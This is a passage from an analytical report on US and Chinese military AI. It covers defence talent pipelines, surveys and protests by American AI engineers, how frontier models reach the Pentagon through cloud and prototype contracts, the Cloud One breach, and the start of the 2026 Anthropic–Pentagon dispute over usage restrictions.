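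Most of these researchers work in China and count toward its national AI resources, but the author lists give no evidence that any of them belong to the military share. The PLA benefits from their work mainly when its contractors download DeepSeek's models. If DeepSeek's researchers had gone to weapons institutes, the PLA might have had more engineers but no DeepSeek model to adapt.

The government does restrict where such people go. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials were telling AI leaders to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Travel limits keep people in China's talent pool without moving them into military work. But they may make it harder to refuse an order to do military work, because an engineer who can't leave the country has fewer alternatives. They also give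 Chinese researchers abroad a reason not to come home.

### The Seven Sons and defence employers

The best evidence of people in China moving into military work comes from the Seven Sons of National Defense, seven universities that also win many PLA contracts. They include Beihang University in Beijing and Harbin Institute of Technology. *The Seven Sons of National Defense* (Murphy 2024) describes them as neither civilian universities nor purely military academies. Most leading Chinese universities answer to the Ministry of Education, but these seven answer to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees both civilian industry and defence production. The ministry funds them and has a significant role in appointing their leaders.

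CSET's *Universities and the Chinese Defense Technology Workforce* examined 2019 employment data from 45 elite universities. State-owned defence companies hired about 6,000 graduates directly from 29 of them, three quarters from the Seven Sons. The companies hired far more people with advanced degrees than with bachelor's degrees.

These numbers cover all subjects, including metallurgy and ship design. If one recruit in ten worked on AI, the 29 universities would have supplied about 600 AI workers that year. The true fraction could be much higher or lower, and it has probably risen since 2019. The data also leave out graduates who joined the PLA itself and people who changed jobs later.

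More recent figures come from the universities' own publicity. *Grads drive local economic development* (Zhao, 2025), an article in the state-owned China Daily, reports that Harbin Engineering University, one of the seven, said about 40 per cent of its 2024 graduates went to work in defence technology. The university may have defined defence technology broadly to please its ministry. The same article reports that 83.4 per cent of graduates from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications joined "national strategic institutions and leading enterprises". That category includes defence organisations, but also government agencies and the country's hundred largest IT companies, so the figure is of little use for estimating how many graduates went into military work.

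Even an exact list of defence employers can mislead. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *重点就业去向说明*, a guide to "key" graduate destinations, names twelve defence technology employers, including the Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China, which makes airliners. The university also counts service in the PLA as a key destination, along with doctoral study, international organisations and major state banks. Labelling jobs as key destinations is a mild form of direction, since the university gives them official prestige but graduates still choose among them.

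Civilian universities also do defence research. A Chinese government agency responsible for protecting secrets at universities has written that "national defence technology research requires the participation of universities", according to ASPI, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. CSET found that the vast majority of China's civilian universities appear to have some connection with the defence industry. These connections can range from a secret laboratory to a stand at a careers fair. Employment tables also don't show part-time defence work, such as that of a professor who spends one day a week on a navy project.

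In 2018 and 2019, 13 American technology companies helped to train some of these people through joint programmes with the Seven Sons, mostly by training lecturers and designing courses in subjects such as machine learning and chip design. But in May 2020, a presidential proclamation effectively stopped Seven Sons graduates from coming to the United States for postgraduate study or research. The ban may have kept American knowledge from some future weapons engineers, but it also removed one of their alternatives to a career in China.

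### Pay and security in Chinese jobs

State defence groups can't easily outbid private AI companies for the best researchers, because the government limits the total wages that state-owned enterprises may pay. But they can offer secure jobs, and in Beijing they can often help researchers get the residence permit that gives a family access to local schools.

Many Chinese graduates want job security. Zhaopin's *2024 大学生就业力调研报告* (2024), a recruitment website's survey of that year's graduates, found that 48 per cent wanted to work for a state-owned enterprise, a share that had risen for five years in a row. About half said they valued stability, ten percentage points more than a year earlier. IT and the internet were still the most popular industry.

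The survey covers graduates in every subject, and most state-owned enterprises have nothing to do with weapons. A student DeepSeek wants to hire has more options than the average graduate. But military AI also needs thousands of ordinary programmers, and a weak job market gives state defence groups more of them to choose from, even without an order from Beijing.

### The Pentagon's own AI workforce

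The Pentagon may employ more AI specialists than its critics think. CSET's *The DOD's Hidden Artificial Intelligence Workforce*, an older study based on civilian personnel records and interviews with 31 experts, concluded that the department had skilled people whom it failed to identify and use well. In the model's terms, this is partly a conversion problem, because the Pentagon already pays these people but gets less from them than it could.

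The department has also lost specialists. In April 2025 Politico reported that nearly all the staff of the Defense Digital Service, a team that brought technologists into the Pentagon, were resigning. The team was a tiny part of the Pentagon's workforce, but the department struggles to find its AI experts and can't easily spare any it has identified.

In June 2025 the Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil, then at OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, who had led research there. They serve part-time as advisers, so the scheme adds very little labour. It may matter more as a link between the army and companies that could sell to it. That link also creates a risk of conflicts of interest.

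Defence technology firms move people into military work on a larger scale. Anduril, which makes drones and the software that controls them, raised $2.5 billion in June 2025 at a valuation of $30.5 billion. Its growth is a poor guide to the number of AI engineers in defence, because the company expects its new Ohio factory to employ about 4,000 people, most of whom will presumably build hardware. Palantir's engineers are hard to count as defence workers because hospitals and banks use their software as well as armies.

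### Clearances and foreign-born researchers

Classified work normally requires a security clearance, which normally requires American citizenship. This rules out many of the country's best researchers. An older study, CSET's *Voices of Innovation*, found that 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. In The Economist's 2025 sample, about 35 per cent of authors at American institutions had a first degree from China, and the same proportion had one from the United States.

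Many of these people with foreign degrees have since become US citizens. Citizenship is also less of a barrier for ordinary engineers than for elite researchers. In a 2020 survey of AI professionals at American companies, 81 per cent of those who gave their citizenship were US citizens.

Commercial models let the Pentagon avoid much of this problem. A Chinese citizen at an American AI company can't enter a classified laboratory, but can improve a general-purpose model that the Pentagon later uses. The Economist examined 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, some of them in marketing and management, and found that 15 per cent had a degree from a Chinese institution. When Meta set up its "superintelligence" laboratory in 2025, half the researchers came from China, according to a leaked staff list. A count of cleared engineers would miss what these people add to American military AI. The PLA benefits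 similarly from open-weight models, but its contractors can't count on support from the models' developers.

### Project Maven and the surveys that followed

The idea that American engineers refuse military work comes in large part from one protest at Google. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to recognise objects in images and video, and Google won an 18-month contract to work on it. In 2018 thousands of Google employees demanded in a letter that the company stay out of "the business of war", and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and said it would not support the use of AI in weapons. Some Microsoft employees objected to a large Pentagon cloud contract the same year, but Microsoft bid anyway and won it.

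Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, tested whether the protesters were typical. They emailed about 4,000 AI professionals in six American cities in spring 2020 and received 160 responses. Of those who answered the main question, 38 per cent felt positive about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project, nearly 40 per cent were neutral and less than a quarter were negative. Many were attracted by interesting problems and access to unusual resources. The most common objection was discomfort with how the Pentagon would use the work, and many also disliked the paperwork and clearance requirements.

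Respondents' willingness to take part in a project depended heavily on its purpose. Aiken and colleagues gave each respondent one of several hypothetical contracts. 86 per cent were willing to work on an American disaster-relief project, compared with 42 per cent for a project to give American soldiers augmented-reality headsets. Only 19 people saw the headset version, and eight of them were willing, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But the gap between humanitarian and battlefield work is statistically significant when the American and allied versions are combined.

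A bigger survey by RAND in 2021 had similar results. According to CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, RAND received 1,178 responses from engineers at Silicon Valley companies and defence contractors, and from graduates of leading computer science departments. Most were comfortable with a wide range of military uses of AI, but 71 per cent were uncomfortable with AI that uses lethal force without supervision.

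Response rates were low, at 4 per cent for Aiken and colleagues' survey and 1.1 per cent for RAND's, so the results could be badly wrong if people with strong views were more or less likely to reply. Removing references to defence from Aiken and colleagues' invitation made no discernible difference to the response rate, which is mildly reassuring. Both surveys also predate the release of ChatGPT and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They are decent evidence that most American AI professionals did not rule out all military work in 2020 and 2021, but they can't show how many would have left a good civilian job to do it.

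### Resignations in 2025 and 2026

Opposition at Google returned as the company moved back towards defence. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that about 300 employees at its London laboratory, Google DeepMind, were seeking to join a union, partly over sales to defence customers. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements to use AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

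Several people left Google. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported in June that a director had quit over the company's military AI contracts. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported in October that the research engineer Sofia Liguori had resigned for the same reason. EconoTimes cites a BBC report that other staff had left or were preparing to. *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, by the researcher Alex Turner, describes how he tried to stop the Pentagon deal from inside, including by lobbying Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior scientists, but Google signed it.

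The 2018 protest led Google to stop supplying Project Maven, but the later resignations did not prevent its agreement with the Pentagon. Google's employees seem to have less power over whether the company supplies the Pentagon than they did in 2018, perhaps because rival companies were ready to do so or because Google's managers had changed their minds. Anthropic's 2026 contract dispute with the Pentagon came from the company's leadership, not from a staff revolt.

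The later protests also concern military use of general-purpose models, which the surveys barely covered. Aiken and colleagues asked people whether they would work on a military project. An engineer who improves a general-purpose model may never be offered one, yet the Pentagon can still use the model. An engineer who objects has to either leave or persuade the company to refuse the Pentagon as a customer. Resigning reduces future work on the model, but the Pentagon can keep using what the engineer has already built.

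Public resignations are also a biased sample. Newspapers report an engineer who quits in protest, but not one who accepts or turns down a job at Anduril. A few departures from a company the size of Google don't show that its staff are generally unwilling to do military work, though losing a few unusually able researchers could have a disproportionate effect.

### Silence in China

Chinese AI workers' views on military projects are much harder to observe. The lack of a prominent protest like the one over Project Maven could mean that most engineers support the PLA, as many probably do, or that they are afraid to object. China has no independent trade unions, and a public campaign against the army would be far more dangerous there than the Maven protesters' letter to Google's chief executive was in the United States.

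In 2019 many Chinese programmers used the code-sharing site GitHub to campaign against working from 9am to 9pm, six days a week. They were criticising employers rather than the armed forces, so the campaign doesn't show that they would feel free to speak about military work.

Secrecy hides other evidence. Beihang University's *2024-2025 学年北京航空航天大学信息公开报告*, its annual report on information disclosure, says the university routinely inspects the internet-connected computers of all staff and teams with access to secrets. It also says Beihang emails its graduate employment report to its colleges. If other universities circulate their employment reports only internally, outsiders will find it hard to repeat CSET's 2019 study.

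Some Chinese engineers may not know that a PLA contractor has adapted their model, whereas Google's staff could read about their company's agreement in the news. Others may object and take a different job. Where private employers compete for their skills, engineers in China can avoid defence work without making a political statement, and this refusal looks the same in the public record as an ordinary career choice.

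## Contract evidence: how US frontier models reach defence and intelligence agencies through the cloud

Pentagon staff have had access to Google's Gemini models at work since December 2025, although many of the engineers who improve those models have never worked on a military project. The Pentagon buys access through a chain of companies, much as a bank or hospital would, but with extra security. It didn't train the models or hire the people who did.

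### From the developer to the agency

A developer such as OpenAI first trains a model to sell to businesses and the public. Training produces the model's parameters, usually called its weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, so companies that don't publish their weights guard them closely.

A cloud company then puts a copy of the model in a government-approved data centre. The Pentagon's "Impact Levels" determine which data each cloud environment may hold. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, describes Level 5 as the highest level for sensitive unclassified data. Level 6 covers information up to the secret level, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). "Level 7", a term Breaking Defense (2026) calls semi-official, refers to more highly classified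 systems.

Approval at one level doesn't carry over to the next, so an officer can't paste a secret report into a chatbot approved only for Level 5. Clouds for secret data are separate from the public internet, and staff have to transfer each new version of a model into them. Google has one cleared for Level 6, as McKay notes in *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD’s Biggest AI Deal Yet*.

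Sometimes an integrator such as Palantir comes next, connecting models to military data and building them into software that officers already use. An officer may work in Palantir's software all day without dealing with the model's developer.

The agency usually pays per user, by the amount of text processed, or both. Companies measure text in tokens, which are short pieces of words. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, processing a 50,000-word intelligence report (roughly 65,000 tokens) would cost about 33 cents, while developing the model may have cost billions of dollars.

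The table gives the usual division of control, though a contract can change any part of it.

| Company or agency | Weights | Updates | Usage rules | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Owns them | Decides when to release a new version | Writes the standard policy | Often sees none from government clouds |
| Cloud company | Stores a copy | Installs new versions after security checks | Adds its own terms | Runs the systems that record use |
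| Integrator | Normally has no copy | Decides when its software switches versions | Sets what each user can do | Records activity in its own software |
| Agency | Normally has no copy | Approves changes to its networks | Applies the law, its own policy and the contract | Controls who may see classified records |

A developer therefore sees less of how its model is used as the model moves towards classified work. OpenAI negotiated more control when it agreed in February 2026 to supply classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the company runs the safety systems, updates the programs that detect forbidden uses, and keeps security-cleared employees involved. It also says that deployment is limited to the cloud, which rules out installing a model on a drone's own computer. OpenAI published this account of its own deal a day after the agreement,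 when critics were already attacking it.

The rules on use have moved in the government's favour. In June 2025 OpenAI said all Pentagon use had to comply with the company's usage policies (Breaking Defense, 2025). The contract language OpenAI published eight months later lets the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", with some stated limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Similar wording led to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Business Law Today, 2026) describes tension between the Pentagon and developers in late 2025 over both intellectual property and the scope of use.

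In August 2025, DefenseScoop could not establish whether the developers with new Pentagon contracts had handed over raw model weights or only given access to hosted models. The difference matters because an agency with its own copy of the weights could, in practice, keep using a model after its developer withdrew.

### The cloud contracts

The US government started buying commercial cloud services well before it had language models to run on them. In 2013 the CIA gave Amazon a contract worth up to $600 million to build a cloud for the intelligence agencies. In 2020 it replaced that contract with Commercial Cloud Enterprise, under which Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM compete for orders over 15 years.

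The Pentagon took longer. In 2019 it chose Microsoft alone for a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Amazon challenged the award in court, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021. In December 2022 it replaced the contract with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, whose suppliers are Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. The four companies share a $9 billion ceiling and compete for individual orders at every level of classification.

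These contracts pay for storage, databases and ordinary software as well as AI, so their ceilings can't be used to estimate spending on models. But they make adding a model much easier, because the agencies have already approved the data centres and agreed terms with their owners. A developer that offers its model on one of these clouds also doesn't have to build its own secure network.

A developer's models may also be missing from the cloud that the government uses. When OpenAI reached its 2026 agreement for classified networks, its models were not yet available on the Amazon cloud that the government uses, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. OpenAI had just announced a partnership with Amazon that could make them available there.

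### OpenAI through Microsoft, Anthropic through Palantir

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early backer, began offering GPT-4 to government customers of its Azure cloud in June 2023. OpenAI's policy then banned "military and warfare" uses, but the company removed those words in January 2024. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had put GPT-4 on an isolated network for US intelligence agencies after 18 months of work. The model could read the agencies' files but did not learn from them, so secret information would not end up in its weights. By spring 2025, Microsoft had approval to offer OpenAI's models at every classification level.

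In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that they would offer Claude models to US defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir's software, running on Amazon's cloud in an environment approved for secret data. The newsletter writer Poulson reports that Anthropic had been working with the CIA since at least late 2023. Meta also opened its Llama models to American defence agencies in November 2024. Fortune (2024) judged that most military work with generative AI still consisted of small projects and tests.

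*A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (Metz, 2026) reports that by early 2026 Anthropic was the only company providing the Pentagon with AI for classified systems. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's approvals unless the Pentagon had made little use of them, since an agency can order an approved model but may never do so.

### Four agreements with $200 million ceilings

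In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI had signed its agreement a month earlier. According to the office's announcement (CDAO, 2025), the agreements let the Pentagon use the companies' technology and talent. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, noted that the Pentagon did not specify which missions the agreements would support.

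These are "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most federal procurement rules. Anthropic describes its own as a two-year prototype agreement. If a prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can usually award a production contract without another competition. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), this kind of agreement is faster but riskier than ordinary contracting. The AI firms in Bowne's research wanted this kind of flexibility.

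The Pentagon has legally committed, or "obligated", far less money than the four ceilings, which news reports often present as sales.

| Agreement | Announced ceiling | Recorded commitment | Date of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, frontier AI prototype | $200 million | $1,999,999 | March 2026 |
| Another of the four | $200 million | About $2.0 million | August 2025 |
| OpenAI, US Cyber Command | $3.5 million | $3.5 million | October 2025 |

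The records come from HigherGov, a company that collects federal contract data. *HQ08832590012* shows that amendments to OpenAI's prototype agreement extended it by a year and raised its value by one dollar. Nine months after the award, the money committed was still 1 per cent of the ceiling. The record for the other agreement dates from only a month after the agreement. OpenAI's much less famous contract with Cyber Command committed more money. *HB00012690001* lists it under training services as "AI platform training".

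These figures are probably incomplete. Poulson complains that public information about other transaction agreements is getting worse, and the Pentagon can also pay for models through a cloud contract or an integrator. Palantir's payments to Anthropic, for example, would not appear as Pentagon payments to Anthropic. Still, counting the four agreements as $800 million of American spending on frontier models is probably very inaccurate.

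### The contract papers

The fullest view of the agreements comes from a freedom of information lawsuit by The Intercept, a news site often critical of the military. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes more than 400 pages of documents, many heavily redacted. The four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting".

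Under all four agreements, the companies and the Pentagon exchange information. The companies receive mission briefings and benchmark data for measuring how well a model performs military tasks. In return, they advise the Pentagon on strategy. According to the passage that the AI Now Institute reproduces, they also agreed to hold "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they predict the dangers of future models. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist and a former OpenAI engineer, called this a conflict of interest because the companies assess the risks of their own products.

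Biddle quotes a Cambridge researcher, Sophia Goodfriend, who says the papers show engineers "working in lockstep" with the department on surveillance, targeting and killing. The papers are good evidence that the companies promised more than access to a chatbot, but weaker evidence of how much joint engineering took place. If an engineer costs $400,000 a year, the $2 million committed to OpenAI's prototype agreement pays for five engineers for a year. OpenAI may have assigned more people at its own expense in the hope of later sales, but the public figures don't suggest a large transfer of talent.

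A separate document in the release refers to "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security work, with "minimal refusal rates". Commercial models refuse some requests, including many about weapons, and a military user would want fewer refusals. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed the document as the signed contract, withdrew that confirmation hours later, and eventually said it was not the final version. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the wording and removed it after the company objected.

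In its explanation, OpenAI concedes that the Pentagon asked for such models, so the remaining dispute is whether the company agreed. The Intercept had requested only final documents, and on 6 February 2026 OpenAI and the Pentagon signed a document accepting an expanded contract with the same version number. But neither has released the version they say is correct. The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright. In the later update for classified networks, the Mission Models section has the same heading, but all of its text is blacked out.

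When a model is specially adapted for the armed forces, they only partly share a civilian product. Adapting a model costs much less than training one from scratch, but it takes engineers' time, and they may have to repeat some of the work for each new version.

### Classified networks in 2026

OpenAI signed its update for classified networks on 27 February 2026, and xAI had reached an agreement earlier that month. On 1 May the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX owned xAI by then. The companies may deploy their technology at Levels 6 and 7.

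"Agreement" is a loose term here because some of the companies had active contracts while others had yet to sign formal ones, a Pentagon official said, according to the Miami Herald. The department didn't say how much it was paying any of them.

Two months later Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary to ask for the full terms. She complained that Congress knew little beyond the fact that the deals permit "lawful operational use" (Warren, 2026). She also asked whether all eight companies had accepted the same terms, and why the Pentagon had picked Reflection, a start-up that had not publicly released a model. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, complains more broadly that even basic information is missing about which AI systems the Pentagon adopts and how well they work. American contracts are easier to study than Chinese ones, but only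 modestly so when they cover classified networks.

### GenAI.mil

Most military users access frontier models through GenAI.mil, an unclassified website that the Pentagon launched in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Gemini was the only frontier model at first. The Pentagon added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026, and all three models had approval for Level 5. It had also planned to add Claude, but dropped the plan because of the dispute with Anthropic.

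GenAI.mil has attracted users quickly. By July 2026 it had almost 1.7 million, or more than half of the people it was meant for (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

The number of users is a poor measure of how much they use the site. In May the Pentagon reported that 1.3 million people had entered "tens of millions" of prompts in five months. If that means between 20 million and 99 million, the average user had entered between 15 and 76 prompts, or roughly three to 15 a month. Someone who relied on a chatbot for daily work would exceed that monthly figure in a day or two. Presumably some people use the site heavily and many others have tried it once.

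The September article *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who tells staff to run every product through AI before bringing it to a meeting. Another official pays for Claude at home and reports getting as much done with it in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems. That official can't connect GenAI.mil to other software, use it in an email inbox or build agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own).

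The twelvefold difference is one anonymous person's impression rather than a measurement. The complaint about agents also conflicts with the Pentagon's claim in May that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of them. The word "agent" may mean different things in the two statements, since some definitions include a saved set of instructions for filling in a form. Access may also vary between offices. Either way, the Pentagon can obtain the same model as a civilian company and still get less out of it, because its own networks restrict what the model can connect to.

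### One model, two sets of users

Copying a model's weights to a classified network takes nothing away from other customers, whereas an engineer who joins a weapons laboratory has to leave a civilian job. Investors and commercial buyers can therefore pay for nearly all of the model's development, while the defence budget shows only what a defence agency pays for access.

Sharing a model between civilian and military users saves only the cost of developing it. Each answer still uses chips and electricity that someone else could have used, and the security-cleared engineers who help the Pentagon can't work on the civilian product at the same time.

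Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was on track for at least $18 billion in revenue that year. A developer with that revenue probably spends more than $18 billion a year, since leading developers have tended to spend more than they earn. If it spent only $18 billion, a two-year Pentagon contract paid up to its $200 million ceiling would cover $100 million a year, or 0.56 per cent of the developer's spending. Other customers and investors would cover the remaining $17.9 billion.

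An analyst could put at least three different values on such an agreement.

| What the analyst counts | Value for one year |
|---|---|
| Money committed, as in OpenAI's prototype agreement | About $1 million |
| The contract ceiling | $100 million |
| The cost of developing a comparable model (assumed) | $3 billion |

The money committed is the right measure of how much capital the government directs to military AI. Replacement cost is more useful for judging whose forces end up with better AI, but it overstates the benefit. The Pentagon would probably not have spent $3 billion on its own chatbot, and it has no use for much of what makes a commercial model expensive, such as skill at writing advertising copy.

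Discounts widen the gap between what the government pays for AI and what it is worth. In September 2026 OpenAI and the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's purchasing agency, announced that governments would pay no licence fee for ChatGPT, normally $15 per user per month, and half price for usage (OpenAI, *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, 2026). GSA says the pricing will last for more than two years. If all 1.7 million GenAI.mil users had such a licence, the list price would be $306 million a year, but the budget would show no spending on licences. This is only an illustration, because the Pentagon buys ChatGPT for GenAI.mil separately and many users hardly use the site.

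The previous sections' investment figures can show how much shared models might matter. Let f be the fraction of private AI investment that does the military as much good as money spent directly on military AI. If f is the same in both countries, the extra military spending that China would need to offset the American lead in private investment in 2025 is:

f × ($285.9 billion − $12.4 billion) = f × $273.5 billion

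If f is 1 per cent, China needs an extra $2.7 billion a year, about as much as the lowest rough estimate of the PLA's current AI spending; at 10 per cent, it needs $27 billion, or about 8 per cent of SIPRI's estimate of its defence spending. Nobody has measured f, and the investment figures leave out a lot of Chinese spending. But even a small carry-over from civilian AI is worth billions of dollars, far more than the recorded payments for the models.

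Some Chinese analysts also think these arrangements matter. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that American military AI used to consist of separate projects, and that the Pentagon is now connecting frontier models, clouds and operational data into a lasting system that it can keep upgrading. The commentary relies on the Pentagon's own announcements, which describe the plan more than the results.

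### Do open-weight models give the PLA the same benefit?

The PLA can use civilian models too. Its contractors already download open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the developers' investors, not the PLA, paid for the training. The PLA doesn't have to pay a licence fee or negotiate a usage policy, and the developer can't switch the model off. A contractor could also put a small open-weight model on a drone, whereas OpenAI's agreement doesn't allow the Pentagon to do this with OpenAI's models.

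The reply is largely right about the cost of development, so the 23 to one ratio in private investment is a poor measure of the gap in military AI. A Chinese military translator with a free model nearly as good as the best American one would be at a much smaller disadvantage than 23 to one.

American agencies can also use open-weight models, including Llama and others that American companies publish. The cloud partnerships add access to the best models that companies don't publish. If those models were six months ahead of the best open-weight ones, the lead would hardly matter for translating documents or drafting orders. It could matter a great deal in cyber operations, where a slightly more capable model may find a way into a network that the older one missed.

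The PLA or its contractors must also find chips, run the model securely and adapt it, usually without help from the people who trained it. The Pentagon can pay Microsoft or Amazon to do much of this and can ask OpenAI's engineers for advice. But the PLA can replace an open-weight model whenever it likes, while an American agency has to wait for its suppliers and security officials.

The PLA could in principle buy access to unpublished Chinese models through a domestic cloud, and the government could press a reluctant company to sell it. In July 2026 C4ISRNET reported that Chinese military researchers had also used leading American models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, to train AI systems for defence. The outputs of a closed model can therefore help a foreign army even if the model's weights never leave an American data centre.

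Cloud partnerships give the United States an advantage, but it depends mainly on how far ahead the best unpublished models are and how quickly the Pentagon puts them to use. If Chinese developers catch up or the Pentagon takes a year to approve each new version, most of the advantage disappears.

### Few suppliers

Before 2026 the Pentagon depended heavily on one developer for classified work. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said this would have been a mistake even without the dispute with Anthropic, because any developer can fall behind its rivals. In September he said about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models, and that all the work in Palantir's software, including the Maven Smart System, had moved months earlier.

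This suggests the Pentagon can replace a model in months, at least when its leaders insist on it. Michael added that users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He was defending a decision he had helped make, and he gave no test results.

Only three of the eight companies on classified networks, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, are main alternatives to Anthropic. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle mainly provide cloud services, Nvidia is best known for chips, and Reflection had no public model when it was chosen. Any of those three alternatives could raise prices or change direction, and the Pentagon, as a small customer, has limited influence over what they build next.

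### Models without military data

Commercial developers train mostly on public text, code, images and licensed material, which contain little about how a particular radar responds to a particular missile. A general model can summarise a report about the radar, but a small program trained on the radar's own recordings will probably be much better at recognising the missile. Developers also can't simply train the civilian model on classified data, because other customers might then be able to extract it.

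Companies that connect AI models to military data can earn far more from the Pentagon than the companies that train the models. Much of the Pentagon's AI procurement money has gone to Palantir and Anduril, which had defence revenue of $903 million and $912 million in 2025, according to the Brennan Center. Those totals include hardware and other work besides AI, but they are far larger than the Pentagon's commitments to model developers.

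Without good tests, the Pentagon also can't tell which commercial model suits which task. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* finds that the department lacks standard, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, especially for open-ended uses. The benchmark data that companies receive under the 2025 agreements could help, though a company that knows the test in advance can tune its model to pass.

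### Security and the Cloud One breach

An intruder who breaks into a shared cloud can reach more systems. In late November 2026, Reuters reported that hackers had broken into Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud platform, earlier that year. Cloud One runs on Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle clouds and holds applications for command and control, logistics and personnel. The Air Force discovered the breach only during a later upgrade, according to DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026).

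The hackers reached the platform's control plane, the tools administrators use to set up and manage everything on it. The Associated Press reported that they did not compromise any classified or mission-critical systems. It isn't publicly known who they were or what they took, and nothing published so far connects the breach to a frontier model. Nicolas Chaillan, the former Air Force software chief, said the service should detect such intrusions within minutes. He is not a neutral judge, as he has criticised it for years for not following the security requirements he set for Cloud One.

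The breach matters to cloud partnerships because the same four companies host much of the government's AI. An intruder who controlled the platform around a model might be able to read officers' prompts, alter the documents the model uses, or copy the weights. Stolen weights would give a foreign military a model that cost its developer billions, and would remove the lead that makes the partnerships valuable.

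Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand have proposed a partial remedy. Their bill would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more to report who can access their model weights, and to report any theft within 72 hours of discovering it (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The bill's reach could depend on whether officials value a deal by its ceiling or by the money committed. OpenAI's prototype agreement has a ceiling well above the threshold, but the money committed is about 98 per cent below it.

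A PLA unit that runs a downloaded model on its own isolated computers avoids the risk of a shared control plane. The model's weights are public, so the unit doesn't have to keep them secret, but the unit itself has to protect its prompts, its data and every separate installation.

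## Evidence from disputes: can each government make its companies serve the military?

The argument from China's form of government assumes that Chinese companies cannot safely refuse military work and that American companies can. Disputes test this assumption better than contracts companies sign willingly, which don't show whether the government could have forced them to sign. The United States has had one well-documented dispute of this kind, between the Pentagon and Anthropic in 2026. China has had no publicly known equivalent. Chinese companies may never refuse, they may refuse quietly, or the PLA may rarely ask for anything they object to.

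### How Anthropic came to refuse

Anthropic was a willing supplier. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and by January 2026 its rules for Pentagon users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The rules had always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These bans existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of seeing or stopping what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

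In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. In emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

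Relations worsened after American forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela that month. An Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether the raid had involved Claude. Anthropic has called the question routine, but Michael told a podcast that it made him fear a refusal or a shutdown during the next operation, as Fortune (2026) reported. By mid-February a senior official had said that "everything's on the table", including ending the partnership, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

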